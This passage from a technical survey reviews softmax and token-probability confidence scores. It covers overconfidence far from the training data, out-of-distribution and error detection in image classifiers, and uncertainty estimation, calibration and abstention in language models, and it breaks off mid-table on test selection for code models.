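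Suppose someone multiplies every value of an input x by a growing factor α, so that the input moves outwards along a straight line. A straight line cannot leave a convex region and return to it, and there are only finitely many regions, so beyond some factor the line stays in one region for good. From then on, the logit for class k is

zₖ(αx) = αsₖ + aₖ

where the slope sₖ and the constant aₖ no longer change. The class with the largest slope pulls away from all the others, and the top probability approaches 1. The proof needs only a mild condition, that no two classes have the same slopes throughout a region, and it then covers almost every starting input.

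With two classes and a logit gap of α, the top softmax probability is 1/(1 + exp(−α)). This is 0.73 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 5 and 0.99995 at α = 10.

Temperature scaling does not prevent this, because dividing the logits by a fixed number only means that α must be larger. But the problem depends on the type of network. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, which compare an input with stored examples by distance, give all classes nearly equal probability far from the data.

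The theorem was tested by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until the network's top probability reached 0.999. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers.

Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. But when Hein and colleagues clipped the enlarged noise to the valid range, the networks still gave at least 98.7 per cent of these images a top probability above 0.95. When the noise is enlarged by a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88 per cent of the values to the maximum, so the image is nearly white with scattered specks. Cameras would rarely produce such images, and the networks may respond quite differently to ordinary photographs of unfamiliar things.

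### Why the scores still work on unfamiliar images

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports that softmax scores separate familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 75 to 99 per cent across a range of datasets and networks, where 50 per cent would be chance. Methods designed for the purpose typically added only 1 to 5 points. The paper partly revises the view, which Pearce had expressed in a doctoral thesis the same year, that standard networks have no mechanism for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

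Their explanation starts with the layout of the last layer. A network turns an input into a vector of features, z, and each class has a weight vector, wₖ. Leaving aside the constant term, the logit is

zₖ = |z| |wₖ| cos θₖ

where θₖ is the angle between the two vectors. A class gets a high logit when the features are strong and point in its direction. Under simplifying assumptions, Pearce and colleagues prove that training works best when all the weight vectors have the same length and spread out evenly. With three classes, they would be 120 degrees apart. The weights of real networks came close to this pattern, although related classes, such as breeds of dog, were somewhat closer together.

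A trained network also filters its input. A digit classifier learns to respond to the strokes and curves that distinguish digits. A picture of trousers contains few of these, rarely in combinations found in digits, so its feature vector tends to be short or to point between the class directions. The table shows the effect for three evenly spread classes with weight vectors of length 1.

| Features | Length | Angle to nearest class | Top probability |
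|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and typical | 5 | 0° | 0.999 |
| Weak | 2 | 0° | 0.91 |
| Strong but in an unusual combination | 5 | 50° | 0.82 |

The even layout matters. In an example from Pearce and colleagues with three unevenly spread classes, turning the features away from the nearest class raises the top probability from 0.665 to 0.70, because another class's logit falls more than the top logit.

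They also tested the layout directly by fixing the last layer's weights in several arrangements and training the rest of a small network on three kinds of digit. They used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. Accuracy was about 99.5 per cent with every arrangement, but only the version with evenly spread weights and the version that learned its last layer as usual detected the clothing well. Since accuracy hardly varied, the layout probably caused the difference in detection, at least for a small network on an easy task.

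To test the filtering, researchers shrank the digits to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels and ran about 100 million random patterns through a trained network. The patterns with the highest confidence had noisy but recognisable features of digits. In another experiment, deeper networks were better at detecting unfamiliar images even after their accuracy had stopped improving.

This is why sketches with one or two input values, like Gal and Ghahramani's, can be misleading. With so few values, a network has almost nothing to filter out, and the easiest way to move far from the data is to make the values larger, as in the theorem.

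### Overlap and extrapolation

Softmax scores can miss an unfamiliar image for two main reasons. One is extrapolation, where the image's features land in a region with high confidence but no training examples. The other is overlap, where the features land among those of a known class, so no score computed from them can tell the image apart from members of that class.

Pearce and colleagues estimated how much AUROC softmax entropy loses to extrapolation and how much to overlap by fitting a density to the training features. A low density indicates extrapolation but not overlap. They counted the improvement in AUROC from softmax entropy to density as the loss from extrapolation, and the remaining gap to 100 per cent as the loss from overlap. The extrapolation figure also includes the effect of ambiguous training images, which rightly receive low confidence. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of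 five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. The table gives AUROC in per cent and losses in points; small differences are due to rounding.

| Trained on | Softmax entropy | Feature density | Loss from extrapolation and ambiguity | Loss from overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3 | 99.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7 | 98.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 90.9 | 93.2 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
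| CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 88.4 | 92.6 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

On average, overlap did more harm than extrapolation, but only because of the three colour datasets. On the two greyscale datasets, extrapolation and ambiguity did far more harm than overlap. The estimate also depends on the density model, because any unfamiliar image that a better model would have detected counts as overlap here.

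Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on satellite images, tissue samples, pets, flowers or bean leaves showed almost no overlap in softmax entropy between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, with an average AUROC of 99.5 per cent. Pretraining probably helped, but these subjects are also easier to tell apart because they look much less alike than CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 do.

### Ambiguous or unfamiliar

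Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, argue that softmax entropy cannot separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. They built Dirty-MNIST, which adds computer-generated digits with several plausible labels to the ordinary MNIST digits. A network trained on it should give the ambiguous digits high entropy. Unfamiliar pictures of clothing got low, middling and high entropies, which overlapped with those of both clear and ambiguous digits.

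They also prove that a single network can rank the two kinds of input in the wrong order. An ensemble's total entropy is the average entropy of its members plus their mutual information. If an unfamiliar input and an ambiguous one have the same total entropy, but the members disagree more about the unfamiliar one, then the unfamiliar input has higher mutual information and lower average entropy. At least one member therefore gives the unfamiliar input a lower entropy than the ambiguous one.

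For example, if two networks output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for a picture of a shirt, each output has an entropy of 0.325. If both networks output (0.5, 0.5) for a digit that could be a 4 or a 9, each output has an entropy of 0.693. Either network alone ranks the digit as more uncertain than the shirt, although the shirt belongs to no known class.

Pearce and colleagues accept that softmax entropy mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, but argue that it should still be higher on average for unfamiliar inputs than for clear familiar ones, which make up most of the usual image datasets. Even on Dirty-MNIST, softmax entropy detected images of clothing with an AUROC of 84 per cent, compared with about 94 per cent in their own test on ordinary MNIST. They also suggest checking the network's accuracy, since few of the inputs can be very ambiguous if accuracy is high on both training and test data.

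Mukhoti and colleagues agree that entropy is a good measure of unfamiliarity on datasets with little ambiguity, so the dispute is mostly about which kind of data a team has. The proof also matters less for error detection, because a system that rejects uncertain inputs has good reason to reject both the ambiguous digit and the shirt.

The distinction can matter a great deal when choosing data to label. Mukhoti and colleagues built a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every ordinary one. With softmax entropy, accuracy never rose above about 50 per cent. With their own score, a feature density similar to the one above, it reached 70 per cent after 240 labels. That pool is an extreme case, but softmax entropy also needed more labels on clean MNIST, taking 245 to reach 90 per cent accuracy where feature density took 160.

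### Scores for new-class inputs

Scores such as the maximum logit and the energy score use information that the softmax discards. The energy score, log Σₖ exp(zₖ), combines all the logits into one measure of their size. Adding the same number to every logit changes both scores but leaves the softmax output unchanged. For example, the top probability is 0.993 whether the logits are 5 and 0 or 1 and −4, but the maximum logit falls from 5 to 1 and the energy score from 5.01 to 1.01. Low values suggest that the input contains little of what the network learned to recognise.

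In experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues, energy performed almost the same as softmax entropy. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, both detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of about 94.5 per cent. Feature density reached 97.9 per cent, after a change in training that helps prevent the model from giving unfamiliar inputs similar features to familiar ones. All three scores did badly on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs of new classes collected to fool classifiers. A ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 50.7 per cent with softmax entropy, 53.9 with energy and 59.4 with feature density.

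Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, compared scores for networks trained on few examples. They trained both ordinary networks and Bayesian ones, which learn a distribution over weights. For the Bayesian ones, they averaged the predictions of 500 networks drawn from that distribution. The table gives the AUROC (in per cent) for MNIST digits, averaged over four unfamiliar datasets.

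| Score | 500 training digits | 5,000 training digits |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, one network | 46.8 | 79.4 |
| Maximum logit, one network | 41.4 | 76.1 |
| Distance to nearest training logits, one network | 86.0 | 92.2 |
| Entropy, Bayesian average | 85.8 | 95.6 |

With 500 digits, softmax entropy was slightly worse than guessing. Its worst result was an AUROC of 14.5 per cent on handwritten characters from 50 other alphabets, so the network was usually more confident about these characters than about digits. Distance to the nearest training logits detected the same characters with an AUROC of 99.1 per cent. Their logits were therefore easy to tell apart from those of digits, and the failure seems to come from extrapolation rather than overlap between the two sets of logits.

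Part of the Bayesian advantage may come from a better classifier, since with 500 digits the Bayesian network was 92.6 per cent accurate and the ordinary network 84.2 per cent. The advantage nearly disappeared for CIFAR-10 networks that started from ImageNet weights, where softmax entropy averaged 90.5 per cent, the maximum logit 90.7 and the Bayesian entropy 91.2. A team with few labels may therefore gain more from a pretrained network than from a different score.

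Distance-based methods can still be much better on particular benchmarks. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, combined Mahalanobis distance on features from two depths of a CIFAR-10 network with a small trained module. The combined method reached an average AUROC of 94.8 per cent, compared with 89.7 for nearest-neighbour distance and 88.3 for a deep ensemble. But the module was trained on house numbers and random noise, and two of the three test sets contained other images of the same kinds, so the lead may be smaller on unanticipated inputs.

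Ray also found that training the features of each class to cluster more tightly improved accuracy but lowered the average AUROC to 93.7 per cent. So features good for classifying known inputs are not always the best for recognising new ones.

### Why a good novelty score can be worse at finding errors

A novelty score measures how different an input is from the training data, while an error score measures how likely the prediction is to be wrong. Suppose a pool contains 100 digits that look halfway between a 4 and a 9, of which the network misclassifies 50, and 100 clear sevens in an unusual handwriting, of which it misclassifies five. A team that can label 100 inputs would find 50 errors by starting with the ambiguous digits, but only five by following a novelty score that ranks the unusual sevens first.

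The maximum logit and energy have the same problem. An input with logits of 10 and 9.9 has a maximum logit of 10 and an energy of 10.6, so both scores rank it as safer than an input with logits of 5 and 0. Yet its top probability is only 0.52, compared with 0.993 for the other input.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measured how well such scores detect errors made by ImageNet classifiers. The 77 test sets were 75 corrupted versions of ImageNet, a set of photographs that are very hard for classifiers (ImageNet-A), and a set of drawings, toys and other renditions (ImageNet-R). All the images belonged to known classes. The table gives the average AUROC for three networks, in per cent.

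| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 85.4 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| Maximum logit | 80.2 | 80.8 | 78.5 |
| Energy | 77.4 | 76.0 | 67.5 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 49.4 | 52.5 | 68.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.3 | 80.7 | 77.6 |
| TrustScore | 82.6 | 83.6 | 80.7 |

Every alternative was worse than the top probability, and on ViT-B/16 two of them were worse than guessing. TrustScore came closest, probably because it compares the predicted class with the nearest other class rather than only measuring distance from the data. In FD-Shifts, the maximum logit likewise did best on one new-class test but poorly on ordinary errors.

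A team that expects both new classes and ordinary errors can use a novelty score alongside the top probability, in line with the two-part rule in *SCOD*. Using the novelty score alone would make ordinary errors harder to catch.

### Attacks that raise confidence

The minimal attacks in the test-prioritization experiments left the network uncertain, which made softmax scores look better than they are. An attacker can also aim for high confidence. The attacker starts from any image, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the top probability, changes the pixels to raise that probability, and repeats.

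Hein and colleagues altered images of noise, and the average top probability rose to 1.000 on all four of their ordinary networks, higher than on real test images. AUROC for separating the altered noise from real images fell to between 0 and 3.5 per cent, so almost every noise image ranked as safer than almost every real image. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because the ranking itself is reversed.

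They then trained networks to give equal probability to all classes on noise, including noise that an attack had altered within a limited range to make the network as confident as possible. This raised AUROC on the altered noise to at least 99.2 per cent, with almost no change in accuracy on real images. Training on unaltered noise alone was enough only on MNIST.

The protection worked only for some kinds of input. For attacks that altered real test images, AUROC improved but was still only 27 to 78 per cent. Among natural images, the CIFAR-10 network became much better at detecting house numbers, with AUROC rising from 85.0 to 98.1 per cent, but no better at detecting CIFAR-100 photographs.

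An ensemble or a distance score makes an attack harder, but an attacker who knows which score is used can account for it when computing the attack. If someone has a motive to deceive the classifier, the team needs defences that do not depend on the classifier's confidence. An engineer who only wants to find ordinary mistakes in a test set does not face an attacker.

### Confident errors from spurious features and wrong labels

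A network can also be confidently wrong about an ordinary image. Suppose a network learns to detect a lung disease from X-rays, and most of the ill patients in the training data come from one hospital, whose scanner prints a small marker on each image. If 99 per cent of the marked scans show the disease, a network that relies on the marker learns to give them a disease probability near 0.99, which is right for the training data. When the hospital later scans healthy patients, the link between the marker and the disease no longer holds, but the network labels them as ill with the same confidence.

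Consistently wrong labels have a similar effect. If annotators label every crossed seven as a 1, the network learns to classify them as 1s, and no softmax score will rank these errors first. If the same annotators label the test set, the evaluation counts these errors as correct.

An ensemble would not necessarily help, because its members train on the same scans and labels and may all learn the same mistake and agree on it. Measuring distance to the training data would not necessarily help either, because a marked scan looks much like the marked scans in the training set.

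The simplest safeguard is to check a random sample of confident predictions. If 1 per cent of all confident predictions are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error. Finding consistent labelling mistakes also requires an independent annotator. A team that suspects the model relies on a particular feature can instead collect cases where that feature doesn't occur with its usual label, such as marked scans of healthy patients.

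### Comparing an image with its predicted class

Some confident errors can be detected from the model's features. Shin and Kim point out that the top probability reduces many features to one number. Near any input to ViT-B/16, a small change along 767 of the 768 feature directions leaves that number almost unchanged. An image can therefore have a high top probability even when its features are unusual for its predicted class.

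Their method, CANARY, looks for such images without retraining the network:

1. It takes the features of the training images that the network classified correctly and removes the directions in which they vary most. For ViT-B/16, this leaves 256 of 768 dimensions.
2. It measures how far the new image is, in the remaining dimensions, from its 100th nearest training example of the predicted class.
3. It converts this distance and the top probability into percentiles, using correctly classified validation images.
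4. It combines the two percentiles into one score.

The main directions are removed because they mostly separate the classes, which the top probability already reflects. In Shin and Kim's tests, measuring an image's distance to its predicted class instead of to all the training data raised AUROC by 5.6 points when the distance was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with the top probability.

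The combined score is

S = w ln(m) + (1 − w) ln(r)

Here m is the share of correct validation predictions whose top probability is no higher than this prediction's, and r is the share with a larger distance. The weight w comes from labelled validation data. Suppose an image has m = 0.6, so its confidence is unremarkable, but r = 0.01, so it is very unusual for its class. With w = 0.7, it gets the same score as an image with a typical distance (r = 0.5) and m = 0.11. With w = 0.95, it gets the same score as one with a typical distance and m = 0.49, so the distance hardly affects its position in the ranking.

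The table shows results over the same 77 test sets. Excess AURC is AURC minus the lowest value possible with that number of errors. It is multiplied by 1,000 here, and lower is better. AUROC is in per cent.

| Network | Weight w | Excess AURC, top probability | Excess AURC, CANARY | AUROC, top probability | AUROC, CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 58.2 | 57.8 | 85.4 | 85.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 82.3 | 81.3 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
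| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 61.4 | 56.9 | 85.3 | 85.8 |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 74.2 | 66.6 | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 87.5 | 78.0 | 83.2 | 84.1 |

The improvement is small but consistent. CANARY's excess AURC was equal to or lower than the top probability's in 382 of 385 combinations of network and test set, and negligibly higher in the other three. CANARY adds about 50 microseconds per image, but it must store the training features, which take up 0.6 gigabytes for ViT-B/16.

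CANARY helped most where the top probability was worst at ranking errors. Shin and Kim checked this with two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in fine-tuning. AUROC rose by 0.42 points for the version whose top probability ranked errors less well, and by 0.08 for the other. The largest gain on a single kind of image was for EfficientNet-B4 on drawings and other renditions, from 81.3 to 84.1 per cent.

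Logit normalization can also repair networks in the EfficientNet family, but Shin and Kim did not include it among their 19 competing methods. A simpler change to the score may therefore achieve some of CANARY's gain. On two CIFAR-100 networks, a score based on distance to the class boundaries did better than CANARY, with AUROCs of 80.1 and 80.0 per cent against 79.6 and 78.8.

Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY also cannot detect an image that looks typical of the wrong class. The marked X-ray of a healthy patient would probably be one. On ImageNet-A, where classifiers make many confident errors, the top probability's AUROC was 55 to 70 per cent for the five networks, and CANARY raised it by only 0.2 to 1.6 points.

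## Token probabilities as the baseline in language models

A language model also ends in a softmax layer, but its classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until it picks an end token. Each step produces its own softmax scores, but most uses need one score for the whole answer.

### Multiple-choice questions

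When the model outputs only a letter from A to D, the task is ordinary classification and the letter's probability is the top probability. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) compares this score on the MMLU test questions with linear probes, which are small linear models trained on the network's internal activations to predict whether the answer is correct.

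The paper's own, more elaborate method fits two linear models for each layer, one to questions the network answered correctly and one to questions it got wrong. Both models predict the layer's activations from those of the previous layer, and the score depends on which model fits a new question better. The table gives AUROC.

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-8B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
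| Top probability | 0.809 | 0.650 | 0.791 | 0.743 |
| Probe on the answer token's activations | 0.811 | 0.829 | 0.795 | 0.769 |
| Layer-by-layer method | 0.812 | 0.829 | 0.795 | 0.770 |

The layer-by-layer method barely improves on the plain probe. The probe barely improves on the top probability for Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, but improves on it by nearly 18 points for Qwen3-8B. Training used about 100,000 labelled questions, far more than most teams have.

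Rounding can give different inputs the same probability, as Jaeger and colleagues found with vision transformers, and these ties may explain part of the gap on Qwen3-8B. Ranking by log-odds would be an easy check to run before training a probe.

### The probability of a whole answer

The probability of a free-text answer is the product of its token probabilities, each of which depends on the question x and the tokens before it:

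p(answer | x) = p(t₁ | x) × p(t₂ | t₁, x) × … × p(end | t₁, …, t_N, x)

*On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda, 2025) gives the example of a question about where St Peter's Basilica is. The model starts its answer with "vatican" with probability 0.8, then either produces the end token (0.6) or adds "city" (0.4). The answer "vatican" therefore has probability 0.48, and "vatican city" has 0.32. A program that leaves out the end token would give "vatican" 0.8, which is the probability that the answer starts with that word.

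Long answers get low sequence probabilities whether or not they are true, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.73 and a 20-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.12.

The usual correction is length normalization, which averages the log probabilities instead of adding them. This is equivalent to the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so both answers would score 0.9. Perplexity, another common score, gives the same ranking. Mean token entropy averages the softmax entropy over all steps.

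Averaging over tokens can hide the model's uncertainty about the one token that matters. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 as the capital of Australia. As a one-token answer, it scores 0.5 with or without length normalization. If the model instead writes a six-token sentence in which the other five tokens have a probability of 0.99 each, the product is 0.48 but the geometric mean is 0.88. The normalized score is much higher for the sentence than for the one-token answer, although the model is just as unsure of the city.

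Chow's rule also applies less directly to free text. A language model first trains on text that people wrote, so its probabilities approach how often each continuation occurs in such text, not the chance that an answer is correct. A widespread misconception can have a high probability even if the model fits its training text perfectly.

### One meaning in several wordings

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It is Paris" (0.3) or "Lyon" (0.2). The entropy over these three strings is 1.03 nats (using natural logarithms). But the first two answers mean the same thing, so the two distinct meanings have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and their entropy is 0.50 nats.

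Computing entropy over strings instead of meanings can reverse a ranking. If the model answers another question with one of two cities, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.67 over both strings and meanings. The question about France ranks as more uncertain than this one by entropy over strings, but less uncertain by entropy over meanings. Sequence probability has the same problem, because "Paris" scores 0.5 when the probability of its meaning is 0.8.

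Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to deal with this. It takes four steps:

1. The language model generates several answers to the same question, with some randomness.
2. A second model checks whether each of two answers implies the other, and groups those that do.
3. The probabilities of the answers in each group are summed.
4. The score is the entropy over the groups.

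Drawing ten samples takes ten generations in addition to the answer itself, plus up to 90 checks, two for each of the 45 pairs. A variant that uses less compute replaces the probabilities in step 3 with the share of samples in each group, so it also works without access to token probabilities.

Drawing only a few samples can miss possible answers. An answer with a probability of 0.2 fails to appear in five samples 33 per cent of the time, and in ten samples 11 per cent of the time. With one sample there is only one group, so semantic entropy is always zero and cannot rank inputs.

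Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues propose measuring uncertainty by the total probability of the answers that were not sampled. In the basilica example, the two observed answers have a combined probability of 0.80, so the score is 0.20. On 500 trivia questions from TriviaQA, this score ranked the errors of the model Falcon-40B about as well as ordinary entropy over strings, and it needed only one sample.

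The calculation fails with length-normalized probabilities. Without the end token, "vatican" scores 0.8 and "vatican city" scores √(0.8 × 0.4), or 0.57. The two scores sum to more than 1, so the remainder is negative. In the experiment, the normalized version did worst, and adding samples made it even worse.

### Comparisons by source of uncertainty

On TriviaQA, Dakhmouche and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.84 for semantic entropy across their four models, and 0.87 to 0.90 for a trained probe. They did not include sequence probability, so we cannot tell from these results whether semantic entropy's repeated sampling was worth the extra computation.

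*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) did include this baseline, among 16 scores for five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen-2.5-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. Its benchmark has 539 facts, each with three questions. One question has a single correct answer, one accepts any of several answers, and one lacks information needed to answer it, so only a request for clarification counts as correct. The table gives AUROC, averaged here over the five models.

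| Score | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One valid answer, plus ambiguous questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.776 | 0.708 | 0.732 | 0.713 |
| Sequence probability, length-normalized | 0.761 | 0.681 | 0.718 | 0.689 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.780 | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.704 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.791 | 0.716 | 0.738 | 0.723 |
| Semantic density | 0.819 | 0.683 | 0.730 | 0.699 |
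| Confidence stated by the model | 0.789 | 0.626 | 0.707 | 0.649 |

Semantic density measures how close in meaning the sampled answers are to the model's main answer. It leads on questions with one valid answer, but falls behind sequence probability on other questions. Semantic entropy beats sequence probability throughout, but by at most 1.5 points. Length normalization makes the ranking worse in every column, probably because the prompt asked for short answers, so there was little length effect to correct.

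Every score does worse when a question has several valid answers. Suppose a question asks for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. A model that has learned both may give each a probability of 0.5, while another model may give 0.5 to a correct faction and 0.5 to a wrong one. Both models get the same scores, but the first is always correct. The drop was largest for the larger models. The AUROC of sequence probability fell from 0.81 to 0.63 for Llama-3.3-70B but only from 0.80 to 0.79 for Llama-3.1-8B, possibly because the smaller model had often learned only one of the valid answers.

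Ambiguous questions cause the opposite problem, overconfidence. The models asked for clarification at most 3.5 per cent of the time, and otherwise chose one interpretation and answered with high confidence. Sampling several answers does not reveal the ambiguity if they are all based on the same interpretation.

The results for single models are less certain than the averages. GPT-4.1's stated confidence in its answers had an AUROC of 0.92 on questions with one valid answer, compared with 0.72 for sequence probability. But the model made only 28 errors on those questions, and the AUROC of its stated confidence was between 0.63 and 0.66 in the other three settings.

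*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to sampling. It tested 21 methods on models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families, using trivia, school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming problems (HumanEval). Two scores based on the similarity between sampled answers did best overall, although this assessment also includes calibration. One of them, Deg, is essentially the average dissimilarity between pairs of samples. On the trivia-style questions of *Why Don't You Know?*, Deg tied with sequence probability when one answer was valid, and did worse on the mix of all three kinds. Whether sampling helps therefore seems to depend on the task.

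### Errors in automatic grading

People cannot read thousands of free-text answers, so another language model usually grades them. If the grader's mistakes and an uncertainty score both depend on the same thing, such as answer length, the score will look better or worse than it is.

Suppose a model gives 500 short and 500 long answers, and 80 per cent of each are correct. A score that ranks long answers as more uncertain has an AUROC of 0.50. If the grader wrongly rejects 20 of the 400 correct long answers, the apparent AUROC rises to 0.53. These errors affect 2 per cent of all grades, but the gain of 0.03 is twice the largest difference between semantic entropy and sequence probability in the table. A grader that favours long answers would instead make sequence probability look worse than it is.

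In *Why Don't You Know?*, GPT-5 graded the answers and agreed with a human annotator on 98 to 100 per cent of the 450 answers they both graded. The paper does not break this agreement down by answer length. Answers to the three kinds of question were similar in length, so length does not explain the differences between columns, but it could still explain small differences between scores. A team can check for length bias by having people grade separate samples of short and long answers, and by testing length alone as an uncertainty score.

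### What post-training does to the probabilities

After learning to predict text, a model goes through post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example answers, and preference optimization trains it to favour answers that raters preferred. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and from PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and works. They measured confidence as the length-normalized sequence probability. The table covers answers with confidence of at least 0.95, and its error rates are calculated from the paper's counts.

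| Model | Base: confident answers | Base: share wrong (%) | Post-trained: confident answers | Post-trained: share wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,475 | 3.9 | 5,499 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,935 | 2.6 | 6,908 | 25.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1,444 | 2.6 | 5,592 | 10.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1,746 | 3.2 | 5,326 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,831 | 3.7 | 8,788 | 23.5 |

So a threshold of 0.95 that worked well for the base model would accept many errors after post-training. The exact increase is uncertain because the counts differ between experiments. For example, the post-trained Qwen3-8B made 1,768 confident errors in this comparison and 924 in another.

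Confident errors also increased with each stage of training. In a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B with published intermediate stages, they rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after preference optimization and 852 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Answers stayed about three tokens long, so length does not explain the increase.

Answer length did distort the count of confident errors for a version of Mistral-7B that answered in full sentences after fine-tuning. It made 13 errors with a confidence of at least 0.95, compared with 186 for the base model, because filler words lowered the average. At a threshold of 0.80, it made more errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341.

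In Huang and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B made 63 confident errors as a base model. After post-training, it made 1,630 when the chat format surrounded each question and 864 when it did not. The changed weights alone therefore account for about half of the increase. The same calculation gives about a third for Qwen3-8B and a seventh for LLaMA-3-8B. These shares seem too small to support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the weights, rather than the chat format, caused most of the increase. A team should measure confidence with the prompt format it will use in practice.

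They explain the effect of the weights through the loss used in direct preference optimization, a common method. For a preferred and a rejected answer, the loss is −log σ(βm), where σ is the logistic function, β is a constant, and m measures how much training has raised the log probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The slope of the loss is −βσ(−βm), which shrinks in magnitude as m grows but never reaches zero, so increasing m always lowers the loss.

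This argument holds for a pair on which raters always agree. If 70 per cent of raters prefer the first answer, the average loss is lowest when σ(βm) = 0.7, and the margin stops growing there. Even then, the probabilities reflect raters' preferences, which may favour fluent and assertive answers, rather than how likely an answer is to be true.

Huang and colleagues also tried capping the margin. After one pass over the preference data, the cap reduced confident errors by only 2.4 per cent. After eight passes, when ordinary training had made confident errors much more common, the cap reduced them by 35 per cent.

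### Ranking the most confident answers

A team can raise its threshold to make up for overconfidence, as long as the score still ranks answers well. Huang and colleagues tested how well scores rank answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, using 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from each of two post-trained models. The table gives AUROC.

| Score | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized sequence probability | 0.661 | 0.723 |
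| Entropy of the final layer's token distribution | 0.686 | 0.732 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.535 | 0.516 |

These values are lower than they would be for a full set of answers, partly because the test leaves out the uncertain answers, which are the easiest to rank. Sampling adds little where the model is already confident, because the samples tend to repeat the model's mistake, although it may still help elsewhere. At moderate randomness, 68 per cent of Mistral-7B's confident errors and 72 per cent of Qwen3-8B's persisted across repeated samples.

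The models' activations seem to contain more information about whether an answer is correct than the token probabilities do. On another version of Mistral-7B, after ten passes of preference optimization, a linear probe on the activations separated confident correct answers from confident errors with an AUROC of 0.80. As with the multiple-choice questions, the probe needs labelled answers to train on.

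### Abstaining and passing queries on

A language model can abstain, just as a classifier can reject inputs. Among the confident answers in the same study, withholding the fifth with the lowest sequence probability raised accuracy from 74.6 to 77.7 per cent for Mistral-7B and from 73.8 to 79.3 per cent for Qwen3-8B. A perfect ranking would have raised accuracy to 93 and 92 per cent, respectively. Entropy did no better than sequence probability at this coverage.

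A company can also send uncertain queries to a larger model instead of withholding the answer. Suppose a small model answers 70 per cent of 1,000 queries correctly, and a large one answers 85 per cent correctly at ten times the cost. Sending 300 random queries to the large model gains 45 correct answers on average. If the small model is right on 40 per cent of its 300 least certain queries and the large one on 70 per cent, sending those queries instead gains 90. In both cases, the total cost is 40 per cent of using the large model for everything.

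In this setting, the choice of score depends mainly on how much compute it takes. Drawing ten extra samples from the small model for every query would take as much compute as sending every query to the large model. Sequence probability adds almost none, because the small model has already calculated it.

The best queries to pass on are those where the larger model is most likely to do better, which are not always those where the small model is most likely to be wrong. If neither model has learned the fact needed to answer a question, passing it on wastes money. The same applies to ambiguous questions, since GPT-4.1 answered all 539 ambiguous questions in *Why Don't You Know?* without asking for clarification. The small model's confident errors also remain, because it never passes those queries on.

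### Test selection for models of code

Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, repeated earlier test-selection experiments on 17 fine-tuned models of code. The models are classifiers that detect duplicate code, security vulnerabilities and technical debt (shortcuts that make code harder to maintain). They compared the four softmax scores with three forms of surprise adequacy, but mostly selected inputs by random sampling that favoured high-risk ones, instead of taking the highest-ranked inputs.

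The table gives the median number of errors DeepEST found with 200 labels. DeepEST, one of the two best sampling strategies, selects a mix of inputs with high risk scores and some random ones.

| Score | Duplicate code | Technical debt | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 76 | 102 | 95 |
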